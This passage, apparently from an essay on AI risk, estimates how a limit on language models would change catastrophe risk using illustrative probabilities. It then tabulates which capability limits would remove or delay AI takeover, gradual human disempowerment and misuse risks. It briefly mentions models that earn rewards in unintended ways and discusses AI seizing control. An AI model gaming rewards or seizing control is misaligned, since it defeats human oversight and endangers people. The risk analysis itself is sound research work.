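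Earlier safety work might carry over better than he expects. Developers already rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train leading models, so researchers already study systems that earn rewards in ways nobody intended. Secure computers, independent testing and rules about who may run a powerful system would also help with almost any design. Most likely, the discoverers would work at a large company or one would copy their method within months, and large companies have the most experience with these precautions. But a small group could skip all of them if the method really needed only a few chips.

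Whether a ceiling helps depends on how dangerous the next paradigm would be compared with this one. Suppose, for illustration, that one or the other eventually reaches superintelligence, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the current paradigm does and 15% if a more sudden successor does. Someone who thinks the current paradigm has a 70% chance of being good enough should then estimate the overall risk at 11.5% (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 15%). If a persuasive argument for a limit lowers that chance to 30%, the estimate rises to 13.5%. If the successor's risk is only 5%, because people use the extra years well, the same argument lowers the estimate from 8.5% to 6.5%.

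I think the extra time is probably worth more than the lost familiarity, if people use it. But Byrnes is right that a limit on language models is no reason to stop preparing for a better kind of AI.

### Which limits would reduce which risks?

The table is based on the assumption that each limit is real. "Takeover" means machines with superhuman general ability seizing control, and "handover" means the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

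| Limit | Risks it would remove | Risks it would delay | Risks it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No computer can match people at most tasks | Takeover; large numbers of human-level copies | Handover | Attacks that need one skill |
| AI can match people but never exceed them in general ability | Takeover | None | One-skill attacks; large numbers of copies; handover |
| Language models level off, but another design would not | None | Takeover, which might then come more suddenly | One-skill attacks |
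| Models cannot keep learning on the job | None, if engineers can fix this | Handover; long secret projects | Short attacks |
| AI cannot form basic new concepts | Weapons that need such concepts, unless people supply them | Takeover | Misuse of known science; handover |
| Chips, electricity or money run short | None | Takeover; large numbers of copies | Attacks that cost $50 |
| Nobody can copy a human mind | Rule by digital copies of particular people | None | All the others |
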